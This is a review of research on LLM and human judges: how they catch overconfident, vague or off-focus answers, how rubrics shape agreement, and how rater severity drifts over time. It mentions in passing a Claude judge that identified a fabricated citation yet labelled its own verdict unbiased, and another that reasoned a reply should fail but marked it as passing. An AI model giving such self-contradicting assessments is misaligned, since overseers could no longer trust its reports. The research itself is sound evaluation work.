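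Hedging doesn't always count against a text, though. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) found that hedging had contrasting relationships with crowd ratings of an argument's quality and with whether the argument changed someone's mind in an online debate. The data are correlational, so other differences between the arguments could explain the contrast.

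EMBER adds hedges regardless of whether an answer is right, so a hedge in its test answers is not evidence of an error. Elsewhere, a judge without an answer key might have good reason to distrust hedged answers, if writers hedge mostly when they are likely to be wrong. That reason is weak for text written by models. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets and estimated a model's confidence by how consistently it repeated a claim. The confidence behind a given phrase, such as "I think", varied from task to task, and different phrases often reflected similar confidence.

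Neither EMBER nor Hosking and colleagues' study directly measures whether judges notice overconfidence. In EMBER, judges are supposed to ignore changes in certainty because they are grading only whether the answer is correct. A judge who treated "may miss milder cases" and "will miss milder cases" alike would do perfectly on such a test but miss the overconfident clinic answer.

### Newer judges and confident wrong answers

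Later models resist tone much better when they can check the facts. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each judge a hedged correct answer and a definitively worded wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The study did not include a comparison with neutral wording, so tone may not have caused the remaining errors, and it misled Claude at most 1.0% of the time.

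Invented evidence misled the judges far more than a confident tone did. When the wrong answers cited made-up studies and institutions and the correct answers cited nothing, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. A warning about false authority raised the three scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. Asking Claude to review its own verdicts helped less, correcting 28 of its 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. When reviewing its verdicts, Claude often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labelled the original verdict unbiased.

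Reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores, still penalise hedges heavily. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including a leading one. They reasoned that a reward model able to do the task should rank answers in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

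The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. This second comparison tests overconfidence more closely than EMBER does, because both answers make the same mistake and the hedged one is more honest about its uncertainty.

Prompting also affects how much a confident tone sways a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate answer sound more confident shifted the probability of the outcome by 0.04 to 0.11 under the baseline prompt, and by at most 0.02 under the most resistant of three prompting methods.

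Comparing a claim with its evidence is harder for judges, and Chen and colleagues' judges mostly failed at it. Some evidence suggests that LLM judges respond to overclaiming in longer documents. According to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), Tyser and colleagues planted overclaiming and other flaws in research manuscripts in 2024 and found that LLM reviewers' scores were sensitive to them. But a lower score doesn't show that the reviewer identified the overclaim.

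### Whether a justification exposes the error

The reasoning shown with an answer can also make it more credible. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, this difference is well within the margin of error, so the study doesn't show that justifications improved or reduced accuracy.

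Three LLM judges improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. This overstates the benefit, because Zhu and colleagues chose half of the 40 problems from those that LLM judges had got wrong without a justification, so the starting score was bound to be near 50%. When the judges could reason for themselves, they reached 85.0% without any justification, so most of the gain could have come from having the working laid out for them.

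For their larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used a measure that a judge can't pass by accepting everything. They sorted answers by whether they were right or wrong, and by whether a judge had assessed them correctly without the justification. They then averaged accuracy with the justification over the four groups:

balanced verifiability = (accuracy in group 1 + group 2 + group 3 + group 4) / 4

A judge who accepts every answer gets 100% in two groups and 0% in the others, for a score of 0.5. More accurate models did not score higher on this measure, and their justifications were less helpful on the answers they got wrong. Rewording a justification to reflect the model's actual confidence didn't help LLM judges catch errors, but adding new information, such as inconsistencies between several attempts at the same problem, did.

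### Polished answers to a slightly different request

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice when an answer has the wrong focus. Of its 419 pairs of answers, 319 are "adversarial" pairs designed to mislead a judge. To make the largest group of these, the researchers paired each request with a similar but distinct one from the same dataset. A weaker model answered the original request, and a stronger source answered the similar one. In the clinic example, the original request might be "Should we adopt this test?" and the similar one "What does running this test involve?" The second answer would be more polished but of little use to the manager.

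The researchers then discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand to make sure one answer was clearly better. Experts who had not built the pairs agreed with each other on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%).

GPT-4 chose the right answer in 73.1% of adversarial pairs with a plain prompt, compared with 93.5% of 100 more ordinary pairs. It did worst on the pairs made from similar requests, at 64.2%. Its adversarial score rose to 82.8% when the prompt gave it rules that prioritised following the instruction and had it write its own criteria and a reference answer before judging. With the same rules, asking it to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its score from 80.8% to 76.6%, because it often argued for the more polished answer. Three reward and preference models scored only 31% to 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

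These figures are from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how current judges would do. Later benchmarks use the same idea, but their scores are not directly comparable. *RewardBench* (2024) mixes LLMBar's adversarial pairs with examples from another benchmark in a section called Chat Hard. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), judges must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing gives 25%. A judge's score on the benchmark's Focus section, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes, is a better place to look for this weakness than the judge's overall score.

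LLMBar leaves much of wrong focus untested. Its bad answers fail to do what the request asked, so it doesn't test whether judges notice an answer that does what was asked but still doesn't help, as can happen with objective misfit. LLMBar therefore favours judges who stick closely to the wording of a request, the habit that seemed to mislead Claude Fable 5 on TASTE.

### Answers that lose their details

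Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, planted vagueness in answers to 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research. GPT-4o rewrote each answer as a broad overview that touched on many topics without explaining them. It then rewrote that version to be concrete again, at roughly the same length. GPT-4o had thus rewritten both answers in each pair, which reduces the risk that judges were reacting to its style.

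Four reward models preferred the vague version of an answer about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of three experts on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three commercial models used as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than the experts did.

The experts agreed less often than the published agreement of 85.7% suggests. That measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The published figure works out to 56 unanimous votes on 98 pairs, so on average two experts agreed about 71% of the time. The experts were the study's own researchers and knew what it was about.

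The edits may have changed more than specificity, because GPT-4o had to make the vague version sound comprehensive and make the concrete version go deeper into the aspect most relevant to the question. A judge who preferred the vague version may have been rewarding its breadth, and an expert who preferred the concrete one may have been rewarding its focus.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' preference for vague answers from about 61% to 38.5% by training them on examples in which the vague, wordy or jargon-filled answer lost. This suggests that the models could detect vagueness but had not learned to penalize it.

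*BabelJudge* (2026) uses simpler edits that need no language model. One deletes names and other capitalised words, another drops the last sentences, and a third pads the answer with repeated sentences. A program can apply these edits to thousands of answers in any of the benchmark's languages, but missing names and repeated sentences are much easier to notice than the fluent generalities of a naturally vague answer.

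### Detection rates for the three defects

The clearest results for each defect come from different tasks and different generations of models.

| Defect | What the judge had to do | Judges | Success rate | Comparison rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong focus | Choose the answer to the actual request over a polished answer to another | GPT-4, in Zeng and colleagues | 73% to 83% | 50% by guessing |
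| Vagueness | Choose the specific answer over the vague one | Four reward models, in Bharadwaj and colleagues | About 39% | 50% by guessing |
| Overconfidence in tone | Choose a hedged correct answer over an assertive wrong one | Three LLMs, in Yin and colleagues | 92% to 99% | 50% by guessing |
| Overconfidence relative to evidence | Change the verdict when a claim goes beyond its evidence | Seven LLMs, in Chen and colleagues | 32% | 5.5% after harmless edits |

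These numbers don't show which defect is hardest to detect, because the vagueness result comes mainly from small reward models and Zeng and colleagues selected their pairs for difficulty. The gap between the two overconfidence results is more informative, since both studies tested LLM judges in 2026. A judge who knows the facts can pick the correct answer despite an assertive tone, but that knowledge helps much less in deciding whether one study justifies "will" or only "may".

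The human figures are even less complete. Experts agreed on 95% of the adversarial LLMBar pairs they checked and on about 71% of the vagueness pairs. This suggests that vagueness is harder to judge, at least when the better answer isn't guaranteed to be obvious. The human studies of overconfidence measured how well people judged facts, so they give no comparable detection rate.

### Why natural defects may be harder to notice

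Most of these experiments make the judge's job easier than it would be in practice by showing two versions side by side. The judge can then look for the difference, whereas someone grading a single answer has to notice the problem unprompted. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested this harder task by giving AI reviewers 115 scientific papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and three systems based on a much larger model did so in 15% to 21%. The best system sometimes noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

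Planted faults can also look artificial. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI reviewer tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) suggests one reason. In the mathematical solutions it analysed, models' errors formed tight clusters, while human errors varied much more. A judge could learn to recognise the usual planted error without getting better at spotting the unusual ones in real work.

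Some natural defects can't be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that LLM judges miss defects when the evidence for them lies outside the text they are shown. A judge would need the maker's leaflet to learn that the finger-prick test had been tried only on hospital patients. It would also have to know what the clinic's doctors had already decided before it could tell which question the manager needed answered.

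Planted defects can be harder to notice than natural ones, as GPT-4's much lower score on LLMBar's adversarial pairs shows. But Zeng and colleagues modified or discarded any of those pairs that lacked a clearly better answer. This gives such experiments an answer key, but it removes the cases in which competent judges might disagree about the goal. The detection rates therefore apply to defects that experts can recognise once someone points them out, and may not cover many of the ways ordinary answers miss the goal.

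## Experiments that change the rubric

Some experiments change the rubric and keep the answers fixed, the reverse of planted-defect experiments. This shows how much of the judges' disagreement comes from their instructions. A better rubric often makes judges agree more, but it doesn't always make their grades better reflect the quality that matters.

### One vagueness item in several forms

Suppose Ruth and Omar grade the clinic answer that lost its details:

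> Hold off for now. The evidence has some limits, so results may vary. Ask the maker for more information.

The rubric has one item: "How vague is this answer, from 1 (not vague) to 5 (very vague)?" Ruth gives the answer a 2 because it clearly tells the manager to wait. Omar gives it a 4 because it offers no reason the manager could check. They disagree about what counts as vague, and even if they settled that, they could still disagree about how vague an answer must be to get a 4.

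An evaluator can anchor the scale by describing each level, and can go further by attaching graded examples.

| Score | Description | Graded example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A decision, a reason specific to this test, and a usable next step | "Hold off for now. The only study covers hospital patients. Ask the maker for results from clinics like yours." |
| 2 | A decision, with either a specific reason or a usable next step | "Hold off for now. The only study covers hospital patients." |
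| 3 | A decision, but nothing else that is specific | "Adopt it. The benefits look worthwhile. Ask an expert for advice." |
| 4 | No decision, but at least one specific point | "The only study covers hospital patients. Weigh that carefully." |
| 5 | No decision and nothing specific | "Weigh the benefits against the costs and involve the relevant staff early." |

The descriptions define what vagueness covers. Ruth and Omar can still disagree about whether "ask the maker for more information" is a usable next step. If it is, the answer gets a 2 instead of a 3. The example for 3 contains a similarly empty suggestion, so both have reason to give the answer a 3. They may also disagree about answers that resemble none of the examples.

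Descriptions of score levels help only if the levels differ in something a judge can identify in the output. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) quotes an official essay scale on which a 6 shows "clear and consistent mastery", a 5 "reasonably consistent mastery" and a 4 "adequate mastery". Two judges could easily interpret those phrases differently.

The evaluator can also split the item into separate scores for the decision, the reasons and the next step. Separate scores would show that Ruth and Omar agree about the decision and disagree about the rest. But each new score needs its own anchors, someone has to decide how to combine the scores, and overlapping dimensions can create new disagreements, as strength and centrality did for Cooper and colleagues.

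Finally, the evaluator can replace the scale with yes/no criteria for this particular request:

- Does the answer say whether to adopt the test, wait or reject it?
- Does it say that the only study covered hospital patients?
- Does it name the information that the manager should ask for?

The answer gets one yes and two noes, which leaves judges little to dispute. They may still differ over answers that only hint at a point, as physicians did when they graded implied advice. They may also disagree about whether these are the right questions. For instance, the second question is irrelevant if the clinic's doctors have already settled the medical issue.

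Graders still disagree somewhat about details when the questions are yes/no. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people applied a checklist to 100 pairs of responses, with a kappa of 0.62. One of the harder criteria was whether a response invented anything, because the annotators had to decide whether the prompt gave enough support for a specific detail. Specificity is also hard to grade consistently. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second grading of 50 items matched the original labels with a kappa of 0.57 for specificity and 0.87 for naturalness, although these figures may not be fully comparable because the rubric mixes types of scale.

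### Anchored scales and checklists for human performance

Psychologists met the same problem when supervisors rated staff. In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced a method that led to behaviourally anchored scales, which attach examples of behaviour to points on the scale. People who know the job write examples of good and bad work for each dimension. A second group sorts the examples into dimensions, and the developers discard any that don't end up in their original dimension. Raters then place the remaining examples on the scale, and the developers drop those that raters place at widely different points. This procedure would show whether people see "the evidence has some limits" in AI output as vague or as sensibly cautious before anyone used it as an anchor.

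In a 1980 review of research on performance rating, Frank Landy and James Farr concluded that the format of a scale made so little difference that researchers should stop comparing formats for a while. Results from education are more encouraging. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in 2007 and found that rubrics improved reliability most when they were analytic (a separate score for each criterion), specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or rater training. They also concluded that using a rubric doesn't by itself make judgements valid.

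Medical educators have often compared checklists with global scales, on which an examiner rates broad aspects of a performance. In pooled results from simulated procedures, inter-rater reliability was similar, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global scales. The reliability of individual checklists varies widely, though. The checklist in *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, which lists 22 observable steps, had an intraclass correlation of 0.99. In *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, a small study of surgical training, the reliability between two assessors was 0.58 with a task-specific checklist and 0.82 with a general scale of surgical skill.

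*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* suggests why some checklists do badly. Eight raters graded videos of 22 trainee doctors, marking whether they performed steps correctly and on time. The ICC was only 0.30 for "correct" and 0.39 for "timely". Both words require judgement, and a yes/no format doesn't define them. A rubric item such as "Is the answer specific, yes or no?" would have the same weakness.

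Among 144 trainees, checklist scores also correlated only weakly with a global rating of performance (0.19, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item competency scale). Random error in the checklist scores explains part of the difference. A halo effect may also have inflated the 0.85, if the same examiners gave the competency and global ratings.

### Overall and separate scores from LLM judges

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall score, with analytic ones. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs of outputs that two judges rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

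In one test, experts scored 250 responses to instructions in two ways, with an overall score from 1 to 5 and with yes/no questions written for each instruction. GPT-4o's rank agreement with the experts depended heavily on which scoring method was used.

| What GPT-4o did | Rank agreement with experts |
| --- | --- |
| Gave one overall score | 0.536 |
| Gave one overall score after seeing three graded examples | 0.585 |
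| Answered the yes/no questions one at a time | 0.464 |
| Answered all the yes/no questions together | 0.167 |

When GPT-4o answered all the questions together, it said yes far too often. Asking them separately mostly fixed that but still didn't beat a single overall score. One likely reason is that Huynh and colleagues ranked responses by the share of questions passed, which gives every question equal weight. A response with the wrong focus can pass several minor questions and fail the only important one. The gain from adding examples was not statistically significant.

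Examples helped more in a second test, on school essays. When GPT-4o graded word choice on its own, its rank agreement with human graders rose from 0.452 to 0.554 after Huynh and colleagues added three graded essays and more context. The same change lowered agreement for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, from 0.547 to 0.507. Both models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the change had opposite effects on them.

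### Rewriting the codebook

Codebooks, the written instructions that raters follow, usually leave out the reasoning behind human scores, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct that reasoning and add it to the instructions. A reasoning model graded each item 16 times, and the researchers kept the first explanation that ended in the score people had given. An LLM then turned ten of these explanations per score level into step-by-step instructions. It also used common criticisms from a sample of 50 to write fuller descriptions of the levels.

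The old codebook for rating the complexity of short stories described a 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new codebook adds that the elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. People had given one disjointed story a 2. Under the old codebook, Claude gave it a 1 for lacking structure, while DeepSeek gave it a 3 because it counted the disjointed parts as complexity. Under the new codebook, both models gave it a 2.

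In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a cheaper method that uses no human scores. Five LLM judges graded a small set of items on each clause of the rubric, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most. The judges then graded new items with both the original and revised rubrics. The table shows agreement before and after each rubric change. Agreement between judges is measured by ICC for Zhang, Gao and colleagues and by Krippendorff's alpha for Han and Kim. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau in every row.

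| Change to the rubric | Agreement between LLM judges | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues, eight tasks, explanations from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.580 → 0.621 | 0.316 → 0.361 |
| The same tasks, explanations from gpt-oss-120b | 0.580 → 0.607 | 0.316 → 0.341 |
| Story engagement only, gpt-oss-120b | 0.883 → 0.823 | 0.303 → 0.391 |
| Story complexity only, gpt-oss-120b | 0.613 → 0.771 | 0.428 → 0.401 |
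| Han and Kim, news summaries | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |

On average, the codebooks based on human scores improved the judges' agreement with each other and with people, but sometimes one rose while the other fell. On story engagement, the judges agreed less with each other and more with people. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest that the old codebook had encouraged a bias that the models shared. On complexity, agreement between the judges rose sharply while their agreement with people fell slightly. Only LLM judges used the new codebooks, so the study doesn't show whether people using them would also have agreed more.

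When Han and Kim rewrote the more disputed clauses of a rubric, the judges agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts did not detectably improve. The 95% interval for the change in tau ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement is possible. As a control, Han and Kim rewrote an equal number of less disputed clauses. This hardly affected agreement between the judges (0.572), but agreement with the experts was 0.516, the highest of any rubric tested on the summaries except for a majority vote that left out many items. Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on two other datasets. In one of these, HealthBench, the rewritten clauses covered only 15% of the graded items.

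The results probably differ because the models doing the rewriting had different information. Disagreement between judges shows that a clause has several readings, but not which one people intended, while human scores give some evidence of the intended reading. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to settle their meaning. The studies also used different judges and mostly different tasks, so human labels may not explain the whole difference.

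Some unclear clauses need only simpler wording. One HealthBench criterion fails any reply that asks follow-up questions, and expresses this as "If yes, fail". Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a reply that consisted entirely of questions, explained that the reply should fail, and then marked the criterion as met.

Tools can also help users write their own rubrics. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents one that grades a draft rubric on how well its criteria suit the task, how distinct its levels are, and how descriptive its wording is. In a 36-person experiment, rubrics written with the tool scored 86 out of 100, compared with 78 for those written with ordinary chatbot feedback. But an LLM awarded these scores using the same three criteria that the tool helps people meet, and nobody measured whether raters agreed more when they used the better-scoring rubrics.

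Trying a rubric on real text also exposed problems. One user narrowed a criterion for organisation after finding that it also measured grammar. Such changes are useful before grading starts, but if they are made later, earlier and later outputs are graded by different standards.

### Criteria written for a single task

The largest reported gains in agreement come from criteria tied to a particular request. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, a model wrote five to eight criteria per question, and the researchers fixed them before grading began. Some criteria require an answer to acknowledge a particular uncertainty, which directly tests for overconfidence. The correlation between LLM judges was 0.35 when they scored a few abstract dimensions and 0.82 when they used the fixed criteria. The researchers left measuring agreement with human experts for later work.

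*RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its grading system with a panel of six experts. The system has more than 100 yes/no criteria for health advice and selects the relevant ones for each query. Its agreement with the experts reached an ICC of 0.876 and a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.291 and 0.431 for an existing system that scores answers against general principles. The kappa was 1.00 for questions about a user's health data but 0.66 for explanations, where grading depends less on checking a fact.

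These numbers don't isolate the effect of narrower criteria, because RubricsTree also selects and weights criteria automatically, unlike the system it was compared with. The kappa compares decisions on individual criteria, so the experts apparently applied the same criteria as the judge. Their agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but not that they cover what matters most in the advice.

The same problem affects a test of *iRULER*. Two English tutors graded essays with its rubric, and an LLM given the same rubric matched their total scores better than one given a general prompt (weighted kappa of 0.88 versus 0.76). Since the tutors were following the rubric, an LLM that also followed it was likely to agree with them more.

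Sharing only a rubric's headings can raise agreement between judges. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three LLM judges graded writing with rubrics they each wrote themselves, and the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), although each still wrote its own criteria under them.

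### When a narrower criterion measures the wrong thing

The main objection to narrower criteria is that they may replace the quality of interest with something easier to count. Suppose an evaluator replaces a vague criterion with a check for whether the answer cites at least two figures. The first clinic answer, which says that cartridges keep for twelve months and training takes an hour, would pass. The good answer, which tells the manager to wait because the only study covers hospital patients, would fail because it contains no figures. Ruth and Omar would now agree almost every time, without the individual errors they made before, but they would both grade these two answers wrongly.

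Bad criteria can mislead careful people too. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged which of two responses was better in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with human-written criteria but only 61% of the time with model-written criteria. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The annotators evidently let the poor criteria influence them instead of relying only on their own judgement.

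However, rubrics written by people are not necessarily good. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve LLM judges' grades, and that the unhelpful items often overlapped with ones people had written. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared expert-written and automatically generated rubrics for 45 queries without knowing which was which, and all three preferred the generated ones overall. One of their objections was that some rubrics concentrated the points on a minor part of the query. Judges who follow such a rubric faithfully will reward answers with the same misplaced focus.

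Better grading can also lower agreement. Song and colleagues asked LLM judges to grade a pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it more than 9 out of 10, missing China's 2021 ban on such businesses. The researchers then had each judge recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before grading. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges disagreed more because two of them now identified serious problems with the pitch.

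Song and colleagues found that this procedure reduced agreement by 21% to 34% across their tests, which they take as evidence that the earlier agreement was superficial. That conclusion is too strong, because the judges had previously shared a rubric and now wrote separate ones, which would lower agreement even if no judge had learned anything relevant. The study also has no human grades to show which scores were better.

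### Checking criteria against overall judgements

Supporters of narrow criteria can reply that experts can catch a bad substitute. The experts grade each answer in a sample as a whole, without seeing the criteria, and the evaluator checks whether the criteria rank those answers in a similar order. The test on figures would fail if experts preferred the good clinic answer to the one about cartridges. The experts must not see the criteria first, because *RubricBench* shows how strongly criteria can steer human annotators.

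Some evidence suggests that useful criteria pass this kind of check. For *ResearchQA* (2025), experts compared answers to scholarly questions and agreed with each other 84% of the time. The best LLM judge's agreement with the experts was 12.7 percentage points lower than that without written criteria and 9.6 points lower with written criteria, a modest gain.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write criteria that reproduce experts' preferences between research reports. Its criteria matched the experts' preferences in 65.7% of new cases, while two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit. But if the correct answers are majority votes of three experts, a good judge could exceed that limit, because a majority is more stable than one expert's opinion.

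Experts' overall scores also don't fully match their scores on individual criteria. In the instruction-following data that Huynh and colleagues used, the same experts gave both kinds of score, but the two rankings had a tau of only about 0.53. Some of the gap is probably noise, and some may come from counting every yes/no question equally. A rank comparison can't separate these causes, so an evaluator would need to read the answers where the two scores differ most to find out what the criteria missed.

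The check also depends on how reliable the overall judgements are. If one expert's overall grades have a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect set of criteria would be expected to correlate with them at only 0.63 (the square root of 0.40), by the ceiling formula used for LMCA. Averaging the grades of six such experts raises the ceiling to 0.89 if their errors are independent. Initial agreement on the research proposals in TASTE was equivalent to a kappa of 0.06. If kappa approximates the reliability of a single judge, reaching the same ceiling there would take about 60 experts. Criteria are therefore hardest to validate for work that experts disagree about, which is also where judges most need them. Even a panel of 60 would approve a bad criterion if its members shared the same mistaken preference.

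## Grading the same work again over time

A developer who compares this month's failure rate with last month's relies on the judge to apply the same standard in both months. If the standard changes, the failure rate changes too, even when the outputs are no better or worse. Researchers use the term "rater drift" for a change over time in a judge's severity or standard.

### Four ways a judge can change

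Suppose Ruth scores five clinic answers for usefulness in January, from 1 to 5, and someone grades the same five answers again in June.

| | Scores for the five answers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 |
| June, Ruth has become stricter | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 |
| June, Ruth uses less of the scale | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 |
| June, Ruth has a different idea of usefulness | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 3.0 |
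| June, Omar has replaced Ruth | 2, 4, 3, 5, 5 | 3.8 |

The average score falls when Ruth becomes stricter. It stays at 3.0 when Ruth's scores bunch in the middle, a habit Jin and Eckes (2022) call centrality, or when Ruth starts to mean something different by "useful". A replacement judge can differ from Ruth in all three ways at once. An evaluator who tracks only the average will therefore miss some of the most serious changes.

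### Examiners over days, months and years

Most research on rater drift comes from examinations, where the same people may grade for days and return in later years. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews the main studies. In one, by Congdon and McQueen (2000), 16 judges graded 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. The judges differed significantly in severity, and individual judges' severity also changed from day to day. With that many pupils, though, even a small shift would be statistically significant.

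Over longer periods, a judge's past severity becomes a poor guide to their current severity. McKinley and Boulet studied examiners in a clinical skills test for three months and found that some drifted significantly, even within a group chosen for being stable. Harik and colleagues used estimates of each examiner's severity to correct the scores in a similar test. The corrections worked for a month or two, but estimates that were five or six months old didn't improve the scores and could make them worse. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency varied so much that they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one exam to the next.

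Raters can change in ways other than severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature exam, which American secondary school pupils take for university credit. As scoring went on, some raters became more or less accurate, and others changed how they used the score categories.

Large groups of raters can be much steadier than their members. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) uses 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to short answers in an American school test. Experts had already scored these answers from 0 to 2. The raters' scores were 0.16 points away from the experts' on average, and this average didn't change noticeably as scoring went on, although individual raters varied from day to day. The measure ignores direction, so it could have stayed the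 same even if every rater had gone from slightly too generous to slightly too strict.

*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, estimates how drift between test administrations affected pupils' final results. Raters of short English answers became slightly stricter, while essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. A pupil's result combines many items, so changes in opposite directions can partly cancel, but a developer who has one judge grade everything doesn't get this protection.

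Training and feedback reduce drift but don't remove it. Park's review describes a study in which Hoskens and Wilson gave team leaders feedback on raters' severity during grading. The raters seemed to move closer to the average, but a controlled comparison showed no real success. The order of the work also affects scores. Hughes and Keeling found that an essay gets a higher score when it follows a poor one, even when raters have model essays to compare it with. If outputs improve over several months, a judge who compares each one with recent ones may become stricter without realising it.

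### Estimating severity with a many-facet Rasch model

A low score can mean poor work or a severe judge. The many-facet Rasch model, which many of these studies use, separates the two by giving each its own number. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes versions in which severity can change over time. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the version for a single task is:

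log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = quality of the work − judge's severity at that time − difficulty of the step between the scores

For example, suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and the step from a 3 to a 4 has a difficulty of 0. A judge with a severity of 0 who is choosing between those two grades gives the 4 with a probability of 73% (odds of *e*¹, or 2.7 to 1). If the judge's severity rises to 0.5, the probability falls to 62% (odds of *e*^0.5, or 1.6 to 1).

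Software finds the values of quality, severity and step difficulty that best fit all the scores. A change in severity shows up as a new severity value. To detect judges who use less of the scale, Uto gives each judge a separate set of step difficulties. If a judge's steps into and out of the middle scores are far apart, that judge gives middle scores to work of widely varying quality. A judge with a different idea of the criterion is harder to describe with one number, but the model will predict that judge's scores poorly. Researchers look for such judges with fit statistics, which measure how far the actual scores are from the predicted ones.

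Uto's version also assumes that each judge's severity stays close to its level in the previous period, and estimates how much it tends to change. This makes the estimates more accurate when people change gradually. It would suit an LLM judge less well, because a provider can suddenly replace the model.

The model can separate the quality of the answers from the severity of the judges only if the grades overlap. If Ruth and Omar both grade some of the same answers, the model can compare their severity on those answers and adjust their other grades. If Ruth grades only January's answers and Omar only June's, a lower average in June could mean either that the answers were worse or that Omar is stricter. The same problem arises if both judges grade in both months but every June answer is new, because both judges could have become stricter by June.

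In Park's simulations, drift in raters' severity barely affected how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into their true score levels, probably because the model estimated each rater's standards and could correct for them. Changes in raters' ability to tell good essays from bad mattered more, because adjusting for severity can't restore distinctions that a rater failed to make.

### Hiding pre-scored work among new work

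Exam organisers create the necessary overlap by having judges regrade a fixed set of outputs, called reference items, at intervals. AP essays normally get only one rating each, so the ordinary grades contain no overlap. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007), experienced readers chose benchmark essays and agreed on scores for them. The organisers then circulated copies among all the readers during the exam scoring.

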